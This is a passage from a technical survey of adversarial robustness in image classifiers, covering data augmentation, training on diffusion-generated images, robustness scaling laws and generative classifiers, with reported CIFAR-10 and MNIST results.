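Li and Spratling also corrected an earlier report that AutoAugment greatly improves robustness. The large improvement appeared under PGD, but under AutoAttack it shrank to half a percentage point (48.71%, against 48.21% for flips and crops with early stopping). Addepalli and colleagues measured a loss rather than a gain. Their training already included weight averaging, which may have left less overfitting for AutoAugment to reduce, but neither group tested this explanation.

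Their scheme, IDBH, combines flips, the new cropping method, changes of colour or shape, and random erasing, with strengths chosen by searching for the highest robustness. It was the first augmentation in their comparison to beat early stopping without any other technique. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports IDBH's robust accuracy under the stronger of two attacks as 50.66% at the best checkpoint and 50.00% at the end of training. This drop of 0.66 points is far smaller than the 8.2 points that Rice and colleagues observed, although the attacks and training setups differ.

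### Operations that hurt alone and help together

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, unlike most real collections. Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, trained adversarially on a version in which a few classes have most of the images, and corrected the loss for the imbalance. Without weight averaging, all seven augmentations they tried raised robust accuracy from 31.78%, by between 0.7 points (AugMix) and 2.5 points (RandAugment). Their dataset also has fewer images than the original, so the extra variety from augmentation may help more there.

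RandAugment chooses among 14 operations, one of which leaves the image unchanged. When Yue and colleagues restricted it to one operation at a time, only contrast changes improved robustness. Three operations clearly reduced it: Solarize, which inverts the brightest pixels; AutoContrast, which stretches the range of brightness; and Equalize, which evens it out. But adding these three to the other 11 operations improved robustness.

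| RandAugment operations | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.89% | 31.78% |
| 11, without the harmful three | 67.80% | 32.12% |
| 11 and AutoContrast | 68.57% | 32.51% |
| 11 and Equalize | 68.33% | 32.59% |
| 11 and Solarize | 67.60% | 32.76% |
| All 14 | 70.86% | 34.24% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that augmentation improves robustness by making the examples more diverse. In another test, robust accuracy rose steadily as they increased the number of randomly chosen operations from 2 to 14. However, adding operations also changes the augmentation probability. An operation used alone alters every training image, while in a pool of 14 it alters only a small share of them. Solarize may be harmful when applied to every image but harmless or useful when applied to a few. Applying Solarize alone to the same small share of images would distinguish between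 the two explanations.

### Test images far from the training data

If robustness depends on the distribution a network was trained on, it should also vary between test images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this on adversarially trained networks in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019). They measured how far each test image was from its five nearest training images, using a network's hidden representations instead of raw pixels. They then attacked only the images that the network classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded on 37.9% of these images, and the success rate rose with distance from the training data. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST showed the same trend.

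This supports the hypothesis for individual images, but it is only a correlation, and unusual images may also be difficult ones that lie close to the boundary between two classes. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often on datasets whose training and test sets differed more. They compared only three datasets, each with its own perturbation budget, so this result adds little support.

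In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the test images. They replaced each pixel value x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, with αx + β, which reduces the contrast and can turn a black background grey. The adversarially trained MNIST network still classified about 98% of the digits correctly, but its robustness fell sharply. They call such images blind spots, meaning valid images that the network classifies correctly but that remain vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

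The table gives results for a budget of 0.3α, scaled down with the contrast. The fourth column, calculated from their settings, is the maximum brightness an attacker can give a background pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| α | β | Standard accuracy | Brightest attacked background | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98.2% | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.34 | 52.3% |
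| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.36 | 82.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 0.44 | 95.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 0.51 | 99.95% |

The success rate follows the fourth column closely. In adversarial training with a budget of 0.3, no black background pixel becomes brighter than 0.3, and the protection disappears soon after an attack can exceed that value. The results with the full budget of 0.3 fit the same pattern. At α = 0.9 and β = 0, for example, the attack can reach 0.35 and succeeds on 75.2% of the digits. This agrees with Ford and colleagues' suggestion that such networks learn to round pixels towards black or white, since a threshold just above the values that occurred in training would produce these numbers.

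Robustness can therefore depend much more narrowly on the training distribution than standard accuracy does. But the distance to the nearest training images hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues reduced the contrast, so this distance predicts vulnerability in their first experiment but does not identify the blind spots in their second. Thresholding also explains little about colour photographs, so the size of the effect on MNIST may not carry over to them.

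### A regulariser that depends on the distribution

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, used an estimate of the training distribution directly. They add a penalty to the training loss based on the score, ∇ log p(x), which points in the direction in which images become more probable fastest. Near the data manifold, the score tends to point back towards it. The penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\big(\Delta f(x)+\nabla\log p(x)\cdot\nabla f(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

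where f compares the network's output for the right class with its outputs for the others. The product of the two gradients measures how strongly f responds to a step along the score, and Δf, the sum of the second derivatives, measures how sharply f curves. The penalty is meant to discourage sensitivity to changes that lead off the manifold, the kind that ordinary adversarial perturbations exploit.

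On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the penalty improved all five adversarial training methods that Kozyra and Reinert tested. Robust accuracy, averaged over AutoAttack and a second attack, rose by 6.32 points, while standard accuracy fell by 0.49. They then repeated the TRADES experiment with different augmentations.

| Augmentation | Standard accuracy without penalty | Standard accuracy with penalty | Robust accuracy without penalty | Robust accuracy with penalty |
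|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 65.9% | 22.0% | 29.4% |
| Flips | 72.3% | 65.4% | 28.7% | 30.0% |
| Flips and crops | 74.1% | 61.9% | 34.4% | 25.7% |

Under AutoAttack, the penalty's effect fell from a gain of 7.4 points to a gain of 1.3, then to a loss of 8.7. The best network in the table used flips and crops without the penalty, so ordinary augmentation improved robustness more than the estimated score did.

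Kozyra and Reinert suggest that the score no longer matched the images. They took the score from a fixed diffusion model but evaluated the penalty on augmented images, whose distribution changed with each kind of augmentation. On such images, the estimated score may point in an unhelpful direction. They say that the experiment does not isolate this cause, and that optimisation or the strength of the penalty could also be responsible. The results for flips give some reason to doubt the explanation. A mirrored photograph is usually about as plausible as the original, so the score should remain roughly valid, but the drop in standard accuracy caused by the penalty still rose from 1.3 to 6.9 points.

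One could test the explanation by computing the penalty on the original image and the rest of the loss on the augmented one. Kozyra and Reinert did this in separate experiments with standard training, where the penalty raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 73.4% to 81.8%. They did not do it in the TRADES comparison.

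## Adversarial training on generated images

Kozyra and Reinert used a diffusion model only to estimate the direction in which images become more probable, but such a model can also generate the training images. Generated images never follow the distribution of real photographs exactly. Researchers can vary the mismatch by choosing a better or worse generator, or by running the same one for fewer steps, and measure the effect on robust accuracy. This tests the hypothesis for density error unusually directly, because the classifier learns from the distribution the generator has learned. GAN images had a small and uncertain effect on robustness in standard training, but generated images have produced some of the largest recorded gains in adversarial training.

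### How much robustness can be lost

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, asked how much robustness a classifier can lose between the generated images it trained on and real ones. They define the average robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D as

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big],$$

the average distance from an image to the nearest point that h does not assign to the image's class. An image that h already misclassifies counts as zero.

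They measure the gap between the real distribution D and the generated distribution D̃ with the conditional Wasserstein distance:

$$\mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\inf_{J}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)\sim J}\,d(x,\tilde x)\Big].$$

Here J is a way of pairing the real images of class y with generated images of the same class, so the formula computes the Wasserstein distance within each class and averages the results. If the classes are equally frequent in both distributions, then every classifier h satisfies

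$$|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)|\ \le\ \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D).$$

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Each real image is paired with a generated image that has the same label, so the generated image's nearest error is also an error for the real image. The real image's distance to its nearest error is then at most its distance to the generated image plus the generated image's distance to that error. Averaging over all pairs gives one half of the inequality, and swapping the two distributions gives the other.

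Suppose, for example, that images are single numbers. The real images of class +1 are 1 and 3, equally often, and those of class −1 are −1 and −3. A generator exaggerates the difference between the classes by putting every image 0.3 further from zero, at ±1.3 and ±3.3. The conditional Wasserstein distance is then 0.3. A classifier that uses the sign of the number has an average robustness of 2.3 on the generated images and 2.0 on the real ones. The difference of 0.3 is the largest the theorem allows.

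Now suppose the generator reproduces the real numbers perfectly but swaps the labels. A distance that ignored the labels would be zero, although a classifier trained on these examples would misclassify every real image. The conditional distance, which pairs examples within each class, is 4, so it detects the fault.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits the average distance to an error, which differs from robust accuracy. In the first example, an attacker with a budget of 1.1 cannot change the classifier's answer on any generated image, but can change it on half of the real ones. A shift of 0.3 lowers robust accuracy from 100% to 50%.

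The bound also does not imply that robustness is high on either distribution. A perfect generator makes the distance zero, so average robustness is the same on generated and real images, but it may be low on both, as it was for the networks that Richardson and Weiss trained on synthetic faces. Here, adversarial training makes the network robust on generated images, and a good generator can preserve that robustness on real ones.

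Sehwag and colleagues express a trained classifier's robustness on real images as its robustness on the generated images it trained on, minus a penalty for generalising to new generated images and another for the shift from generated to real images. Training on more images should reduce the first penalty, and using a better generator should reduce the second. Their theorem limits only the second penalty. If a share p of the training set is real, this limit falls to 1 − p times the original distance between generated and real images.

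To check the theorem, Sehwag and colleagues used ten classes, each a normal distribution in 128 dimensions. They adversarially trained a small convolutional network on these classes, then altered the means and covariances to create proxy distributions. For each proxy, they compared the change in the network's average robustness with a slightly larger version of the Wasserstein distance that has an exact formula for normal distributions. The change was always smaller, but this mainly illustrates the theorem, which is already proven. They also proved that no tighter general bound can depend on the distance alone, because for any classifier there is a proxy distribution that reaches the theorem's bound.

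For photographs, samples give a poor estimate of the distance between the real and generated distributions. Sehwag and colleagues found that images from one of the best generators were on average 9.34 away from the nearest real image in pixel space, so any pairing of the generated images with that finite set of real images has an average distance of at least 9.34. If this is Euclidean distance with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it is many times larger than the usual perturbation budget of 0.5, and a bound calculated from it would guarantee nothing. The underlying distributions may be much closer together than the samples are, but nobody can calculate the distance between them directly.

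### Ranking the generators

The usual score for generated images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network pretrained on ImageNet converts real and generated images into lists of features. One fits a normal distribution to each set of features, with means μ and covariance matrices Σ, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

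where r stands for real and g for generated. A lower score is better. FID is itself a squared Wasserstein distance between the two fitted normal distributions, but it compares abstract features, while attacks change pixels, and it ignores the labels.

Sehwag and colleagues proposed a different measure, called ARC. They train a network, the discriminator, to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbs both. Without an attacker, this is too easy to be informative. An 18-layer residual network identified the source of at least 98% of the images for all seven generators they tested. As the attacker's budget ε grows, the best possible accuracy R*(ε) falls towards 50%, and it falls sooner if the two distributions are close. ARC is the area between this curve and the 50% line:

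$$\mathrm{ARC}=\int_0^\infty\Big(R^*(\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon.$$

The exaggerating generator places each generated number 0.3 from its real partner. A discriminator can tell them apart perfectly until the attacker's budget reaches 0.15, which is enough to move both numbers to the midpoint between them. ARC is then 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, a quarter of the conditional Wasserstein distance. Sehwag and colleagues prove that four times ARC cannot exceed that distance, so a high ARC rules out a close match. A low ARC does not guarantee a close match, since the generator with swapped labels has an ARC of zero.

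They compared the measures on CIFAR-10 by training a separate network on one million images from each generator, with no real images. DDPM is a diffusion model, and the other six generators are GANs. The table gives robust accuracy after adversarial training and standard accuracy after standard training, both on real test images.

| Generator | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
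| DDPM | 53.1% | 94.8% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 91.2% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 92.3% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 92.7% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 87.4% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 84.9% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 86.7% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

ARC put all seven generative models in the right order, which a random ranking has a 1 in 5,040 chance of doing. FID did much worse, ranking StyleGAN above DDPM and placing WGAN-ALP last, although WGAN-ALP's images produced the third most robust network. Computing FID with a network trained on CIFAR-10 did not help.

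ARC predicts the order of the generators better than the size of the differences. ARC more than tripled from StyleGAN to WGAN-ALP, while robust accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. It rose by less than half from WGAN-ALP to DiffBigGAN, but robust accuracy fell by 11 points. Calculating ARC also requires adversarial training on the same million images with the same type of network, so some agreement is expected.

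Every generator supplied the same number of images, so these results support the hypothesis for density error, provided that "learned the distribution badly" refers to differences that small pixel changes cannot hide. They also show that the images that improve accuracy more can improve robustness less. Training on E2GAN's images gave higher standard accuracy than training on StyleGAN's, but robust accuracy was more than five points lower.

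The contrast was just as clear when Sehwag and colleagues trained a wide residual network on both real and generated images. A published baseline without generated images had a standard accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 53.1%. With StyleGAN images, standard accuracy was higher, at 86.0%, but robust accuracy was slightly lower, at 52.5%. With DDPM images, standard accuracy was 87.0% and robust accuracy was 60.6%.

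Quality also varies within a single generator's output. Sehwag and colleagues ranked six million DDPM images by how strongly a robust discriminator identified them as generated, then split them into ten equal groups. They trained one network on each group and the real images. Robust accuracy differed by up to four points between the least and the most recognisable group. The generator and the number of images were the same for every group, but the discriminator may also have picked out images with wrong labels. The DDPM images came without labels, and the classifiers that Sehwag and colleagues tried for labelling them disagreed on up to a tenth of the images.

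### Varying quality with a fixed number of images

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. For each of three generators, they added one million generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set and tuned the mixture of real and generated images. DDPM raised robust accuracy by 6.29 points, BigGAN (a GAN) by 1.55, and VDVAE (a variational autoencoder, which decodes images from latent codes) by 1.07. They had trained BigGAN until it matched DDPM on the Inception Score, another common measure of image quality, so that score also failed to predict robustness.

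To look for an explanation, they took 10,000 images from each collection in the table and recorded whether each image's nearest neighbour, measured by perceptual similarity, came from the CIFAR-10 training set, the test set, or the collection itself.

| Images | Training set | Test set | Same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, from a larger web collection | 30.1% | 29.2% | 40.7% |
| DDPM | 21.8% | 20.2% | 58.1% |
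| BigGAN | 11.5% | 10.5% | 78.0% |
| VDVAE | 6.7% | 5.8% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 84.0% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| Mixup | 95.9% | 0.3% | 3.8% |

BigGAN and VDVAE images mostly resembled one another, which suggests they were either too uniform or too far from real photographs. DDPM images came closest to the pattern of new real images. CutMix and Mixup images stayed close to the training images they came from. This explains why a generator can add variety that these augmentations cannot, but three generators are too few to separate the effects of variety and realism.

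Different generators differ in many ways at once. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test with a single type of generator, a newer diffusion model called EDM. They varied the number of steps EDM takes to produce an image, since too few steps produce a poor image. At each setting they generated one million images and trained the same wide network on real and generated images mixed in the same proportions. They tested one version of EDM that takes the desired class as an input and one that doesn't, whose images have to be labelled afterwards.

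| Class given to the generator | Steps | FID | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% | 65.0% |
| Yes | 10 | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% | 69.1% |
| Yes | 20 | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% | 69.5% |
| No | 5 | 37.78 | 88.00% | 57.19% | 65.0% |
| No | 10 | 2.64 | 89.40% | 61.92% | 69.3% |
| No | 20 | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% | 69.6% |

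Increasing the number of steps from 5 to 20 raised robust accuracy by more than five points. The networks also kept a larger share of their correct answers under attack, so higher standard accuracy does not explain the whole gain. Since little else changed, this is the best evidence that a more accurately learned distribution makes adversarial training more effective.

Nearly all of the improvement came between 5 and 10 steps. Below an FID of about 2.5, further gains were around half a point, compared with a standard deviation of 0.12 points between repeated runs. Even the worst images did no harm. Without generated images, the best robust accuracy was 54.37%, which is 3.4 points lower than with the five-step images. (By default, Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the fifth that a classifier scored highest, which may have removed the worst ones.)

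FID tracked robust accuracy well within each version of the generator but not between versions, just as it had not between diffusion models and GANs. Class-conditional images with an FID of 2.48 produced a more robust network than unconditional images with an FID of 1.96. The two networks kept almost the same share of their correct answers under attack, so conditioning helped by raising standard accuracy, perhaps because the images had more reliable labels.

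### Quantity and training time

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of images while keeping the generator and the training time constant. More images improved robustness, consistent with the theory of Schmidt and colleagues. The table gives the best robust accuracy reached during training and how much it had changed by the end.

| Generated images | Best robust accuracy | Change by the end |
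|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | −6.86 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | −0.80 |
| 1 million | 63.35% | +0.15 |
| 50 million | 64.53% | −0.02 |

Half a million generated images were enough to eliminate robust overfitting. Beyond one million, more images helped little unless training also lasted longer. With 20 million, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%.

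Stronger augmentation was unnecessary once generated images were available. With one million images, flips and crops gave a robust accuracy of 63.35%, while CutMix, AutoAugment, RandAugment, Cutout and IDBH gave between 62.81% and 63.30%. This fits the view that augmentation helped earlier networks mainly by reducing robust overfitting, which no longer occurred.

### The best results on CIFAR-10

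The table tracks the highest robust accuracies at a budget of 8/255 among networks trained without additional real images. The last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

| Year | Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% | 67.0% |
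| 2021 | 1 million (DDPM), with CutMix | 88.54% | 64.20% | 72.5% |
| 2023 | 50 million (EDM) | 93.25% | 70.69% | 75.8% |
| 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 78.7% |

Using a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with only cars and trucks, Sehwag and colleagues found that standard and robust accuracy rose together as they added generated images. The difference in standard accuracy between standard and adversarial training almost vanished, which suggests that adversarial training lowers standard accuracy partly because there are too few images.

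Better generators account for only part of the progress after 2021. Wang and colleagues reached 65.54% with one million EDM images and a network of the same size as the 2021 one, 1.3 points more than with DDPM images and CutMix. Using 50 million EDM images and training longer added the other 5.2 points. But a network of that size trained equally long on 100 million DDPM images had reached only 66.11%, 4.6 points less. The generator's quality therefore seems to matter more when there are many images, although the two training methods also differed in other ways.

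The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is less complete. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the model of Bartoldson and colleagues first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and that of Wang and colleagues fifth, but does not date the ranking, so a newer entry may have overtaken them. Robust accuracy is higher for the Euclidean budget of about 0.5, where Wang and colleagues reached 84.86% and *VanillaBench* lists a network called MeanSparse at 87.28%, with a standard accuracy of 95.51%.

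### Scaling laws with a term for quality

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this approach can go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, with almost no repeats, using seven generator settings with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. They then fitted a formula for the test loss. Written out with F for the FID, N for the number of parameters and M for the number of images, it is

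$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{M^{\beta}}+E\,(1+F)^{\kappa}.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term remains however large both become, and it increases with the FID. In the fitted formula, the remaining loss is 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for a hypothetical generator with an FID of zero, so slightly wrong images lead to a worse result than perfect ones even when the supply is unlimited. This effect resembles the shift penalty of Sehwag and colleagues, though the loss here combines standard and adversarial error.

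Adding more images also helps less when the images are poor. With ten times as much computation, it would be best to use about 1.9 times as many images if their FID is 35.54, or about 2.7 times as many if it is 1.76, and to spend the rest of the computation on a larger network.

The formula predicted the loss well for two generator settings that were not used to fit it. It fitted poorly when Bartoldson and colleagues included the worst generator, which required a more complicated version. They used their formulas to choose network and dataset sizes, and the resulting network, with 79 million parameters, reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%. Wang and colleagues' network reached 70.69% with 267 million parameters and the same amount of computation.

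The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% with perfect images and unlimited computation. To compare this with human performance, three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would classify all the other test images correctly. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images were not valid adversarial examples, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else, so the original label no longer applied. With those images excluded, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

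The agreement between the two figures may be partly accidental. The participants were a few members of the research team, and the results imply that they mislabelled more than a tenth of the same images before the attack. The attack also targeted the network, not the participants. Still, the measured 73.71% casts further doubt on the ceiling of 67.49% that Zhang and Sun calculated for the much smaller budget of 2/255. Their ceiling concerns provable robustness, but they derived it from the data, so it should hold for every classifier.

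### Generators trained on the same images

The CIFAR-10 generators in these experiments learned from the same 50,000 training images as the classifiers they were meant to improve. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one classifier entirely on generated images, and it reached 71.7%. All the information in those images came from the original training set and the design of the generator, which presumably adds a better estimate of what lies between the known photographs. The nearest neighbours of DDPM's images were in the training set about as often as in the test set, which suggests that DDPM did not merely copy its training images.

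Wang and colleagues computed FID against the original training images, so it would not reveal memorisation. A generator that reproduced those images exactly would have a perfect FID of zero, but adversarial training on its output would be no better than training on the original set and would lead to the same robust overfitting. The extrapolation to an FID of zero therefore assumes that the generator reaches this score by learning the distribution, not by memorising the training images.

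New real images still helped more than generated ones in the 2021 experiments. Half a million real images gave a wide network a robust accuracy of 63.05%, while a million DDPM images gave it 60.73%. Sehwag and colleagues gained only 0.3 points by adding 400,000 diffusion-generated images to a reduced-size version of ImageNet, which already has 1.2 million real images.

A generator may also have learned things that its samples don't show. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trained classifiers to align their internal representations with those of a diffusion model. This consistently improved adversarial training, beyond the benefit of adding generated images.

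## Classifiers built on a model of the images

A generative model can also classify images itself, instead of supplying training images for another network. If classifiers are vulnerable because they model the image distribution poorly, a classifier built on a good model of that distribution should resist attack. Such a classifier also assigns every input a density, and a very low density can indicate that an image is unlike the training data.

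Such a classifier learns a separate density p(x|y) for each class y and applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y|x)=\frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x|k)\,p(k)}.$$

If all classes are equally common, a classifier built on a model of the images picks the class under which the image is most probable. Suppose an image is 20 times more probable as a cat than as a dog and practically impossible as anything else. The classifier then gives "cat" a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. Richardson and Weiss's optimal rule for synthetic faces works this way with exact densities, and even that rule can be fragile when one class varies much less than the other. For photographs, the classifier has to learn the densities, which introduces errors into them.

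### Low density as a warning sign

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) measured the probability of adversarial images with PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each colour value from the values before it. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and attacked a separate residual network with FGSM and several iterative attacks at a budget of 8/255. PixelCNN assigned systematically lower probability to the adversarial images than to clean ones, although it had no information about the attacks or the network.

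Random noise with the same limit per pixel also lowered the probability, but reduced accuracy much less. A low probability is therefore a sign that someone has altered an image, but a poor guide to whether the change will fool a classifier.

Song and colleagues also used the model to repair images. Their program goes through the colour values in turn, replaces each with the most probable value within a small range, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. They reported that this purification raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack from 32% to 70%. They considered it impractical to attack the purifier and the classifier together because the gradients vanish through the purifier.

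*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes an attack that overcame this obstacle. For a normally trained network behind the purifier, the attack lowered accuracy at 8/255 from the claimed 46% to 9%. Adding the purifier to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness.

### Idealised models without adversarial examples

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, studied Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks that all fit the training data. These networks agree near the training images and can disagree far from them, so their disagreement can replace an explicit density as a sign that an image is far from the training data.

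The measure of disagreement is the mutual information between the network's weights ω and the label:

$$I=H\big(\mathbb{E}_\omega[p_\omega]\big)-\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(p_\omega)\big],$$

where p_ω is one network's probability for the first of two classes and H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 0 for certainty. If half the networks are certain of "cat" and half of "dog", I is 1 bit. If all of them give both classes a probability of one half, I is 0, because the image itself is ambiguous and the networks agree about that.

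Call a prediction confident if its probability is above 0.9. Gal and Smith count two things as adversarial examples: an input far from the training data that gets a confident label, and a small perturbation that turns one confident label into another. They assume that no training image has two labels, and impose two conditions on the model:

- It gives the right label with certainty to every training image, and to every transformed version of it that the data distribution treats as equivalent.
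- Each of these points has a ball around it in which the prediction stays confident, and outside all the balls I is greater than the entropy of a 90% prediction, about 0.47 bits.

The proof relies on the output being continuous, which means that some such ball exists around each point and that the label inside it is both confident and right. Outside the balls, the entropy of the averaged prediction is at least I and so exceeds 0.47 bits. The probability must then lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the prediction is not confident, and neither kind of adversarial example can occur.

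On the concentric spheres, a model that treats all rotations of a point alike needs only one training point from each sphere to meet the first condition. Gal and Smith attribute the errors Gilmer and colleagues' network made on the spheres themselves to its lack of rotation invariance.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions, and Gal and Smith say that they have not proved that any such network exists. Continuity also doesn't guarantee that the balls are large enough to be useful. If the ball around an image has a radius of 0.01, a perturbation of 0.02 may leave the model unsure. The theorem doesn't count that as an adversarial example, although the attacker has still prevented a correct answer.

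### Where real networks break the conditions

The first condition holds only roughly, because nobody can list all the transformations that leave a photograph's label unchanged. Gal and Smith give more attention to the second condition, which requires uncertainty to rise quickly enough as inputs move away from the data.

Gal and Smith tested it on artificial digits whose density they could calculate. They averaged over networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but too slow for large networks. The sampled networks disagreed more where the density was low, as the theory requires. Gal and Smith then attacked this model and an ordinary network with an iterative gradient attack. The table gives the share of labels that changed.

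| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary network: attack | Ordinary network: random noise | Bayesian network: attack | Bayesian network: random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 32% | 23% |

The Bayesian network was much harder to attack but much easier to disturb with plain noise. Drawing a new random network for every gradient may have weakened the attack, so 32% is a lower limit on what a better one could achieve.

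Larger networks need approximations that take less computation, such as dropout, which switches off random units and treats the variation in the output as uncertainty. Gal and Smith found "holes" in this uncertainty, where the dropout network was confident even though the images were far from any training digit. They exploited these holes with an attack that needs no gradients. It queries the model over a grid of generated images and keeps the confidently classified ones that are furthest from the data. The resulting images were meaningless shapes that the network labelled as digits with high confidence.

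Averaging several dropout networks made their uncertainty better at distinguishing attacked images from clean ones. On photographs of cats and dogs, a single dropout network's uncertainty was higher for an attacked image than for a clean one 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging five networks raised this to 77%.

### From digits to photographs

The first strong results for generative classifiers came from MNIST. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) built an "analysis by synthesis" classifier, which judges an input by how well each class's learned distribution accounts for it. They attacked it with and without gradients, in three norms, and designed one attack for their model. They reported state-of-the-art robustness in all three norms, and most of the successful adversarial examples looked visibly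 more like the other digit.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues tried to repeat this success on photographs in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019). They used flow models, which convert an image into a vector with a simple distribution through reversible steps, so the image's density under the model can be computed exactly. Their best model classified 99.3% of MNIST digits and 84.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. It also rejected any input whose density was below a threshold, so an attacker had to change the predicted label while keeping the density above that threshold.

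The boundary attack, which needs no gradients, starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the target image while keeping the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, it caused a misclassification every time within a Euclidean budget of 33/255 (about 0.13), so robust accuracy was zero. On MNIST, it never succeeded within a budget of 1.5.

That zero overstates the robustness of the MNIST models. A simpler version of the attack, which ignored the density threshold, produced undetected errors for 36% to 43% of the digits. The version designed to evade detection did worse because it could not cross the low-density region between two digits. The simpler version could, and it sometimes ended in a region of high density.

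Fetaya and colleagues checked for such a region by blending pairs of images from different classes. On MNIST, the density fell steeply between the two digits, and only 0.5% of the 1,487 pairs stayed above the threshold throughout the blend. On CIFAR-10, the blends had slightly higher density on average than real photographs, and all 1,179 pairs stayed above the threshold. The CIFAR-10 model thus made a clear density error by assigning high density to blended images that hardly occur in the data.

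### Likelihood spent on the background

A model can have a good overall likelihood and still classify badly, because the label accounts for so little of the likelihood. One can express a probability p as −log₂ p, the number of bits that an ideal compression program would need. For an image and its label together, this is

$$-\log_2 p(x,y)=-\log_2 p(x)-\log_2 p(y|x).$$

With ten equally common classes, the second term is only log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for a model that ignores the label entirely. The first term is about 10,700 bits for a CIFAR-10 image under Fetaya and colleagues' models. When they trained for likelihood alone, accuracy was 56.8%. Adding a classification loss raised accuracy to 83.2% but worsened the likelihood, making the description of each image about 215 bits longer.

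In an invented example, an image shows a 3 in front of dense foliage. Model A needs 4,605 bits to describe the image as a 3 and 4,600 to describe it as an 8. Model B needs 4,700 bits for the 3 and 4,710 for the 8. A has the higher likelihood because it predicts the leaves better, but Bayes' rule gives odds of 32 to 1 for the 8 under A and about 1,000 to 1 for the 3 under B. B's margin is still only 10 bits in 4,700, so an attacker can reverse its answer by altering the leaves in a way that adds 11 more bits to the description as a 3 than to the description as an 8.

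Fetaya and colleagues built a dataset by putting MNIST digits on greyscale CIFAR-10 backgrounds. Describing an image took about 4,690 bits, compared with about 1,130 for plain digits, while accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. The model assigned blends of two images as much probability as real images, as it did on CIFAR-10. They did not report attacks on this dataset, but the result indicates that background detail, rather than the difficulty of telling the classes apart, caused the failure on photographs.

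### Nearly perfect and still vulnerable

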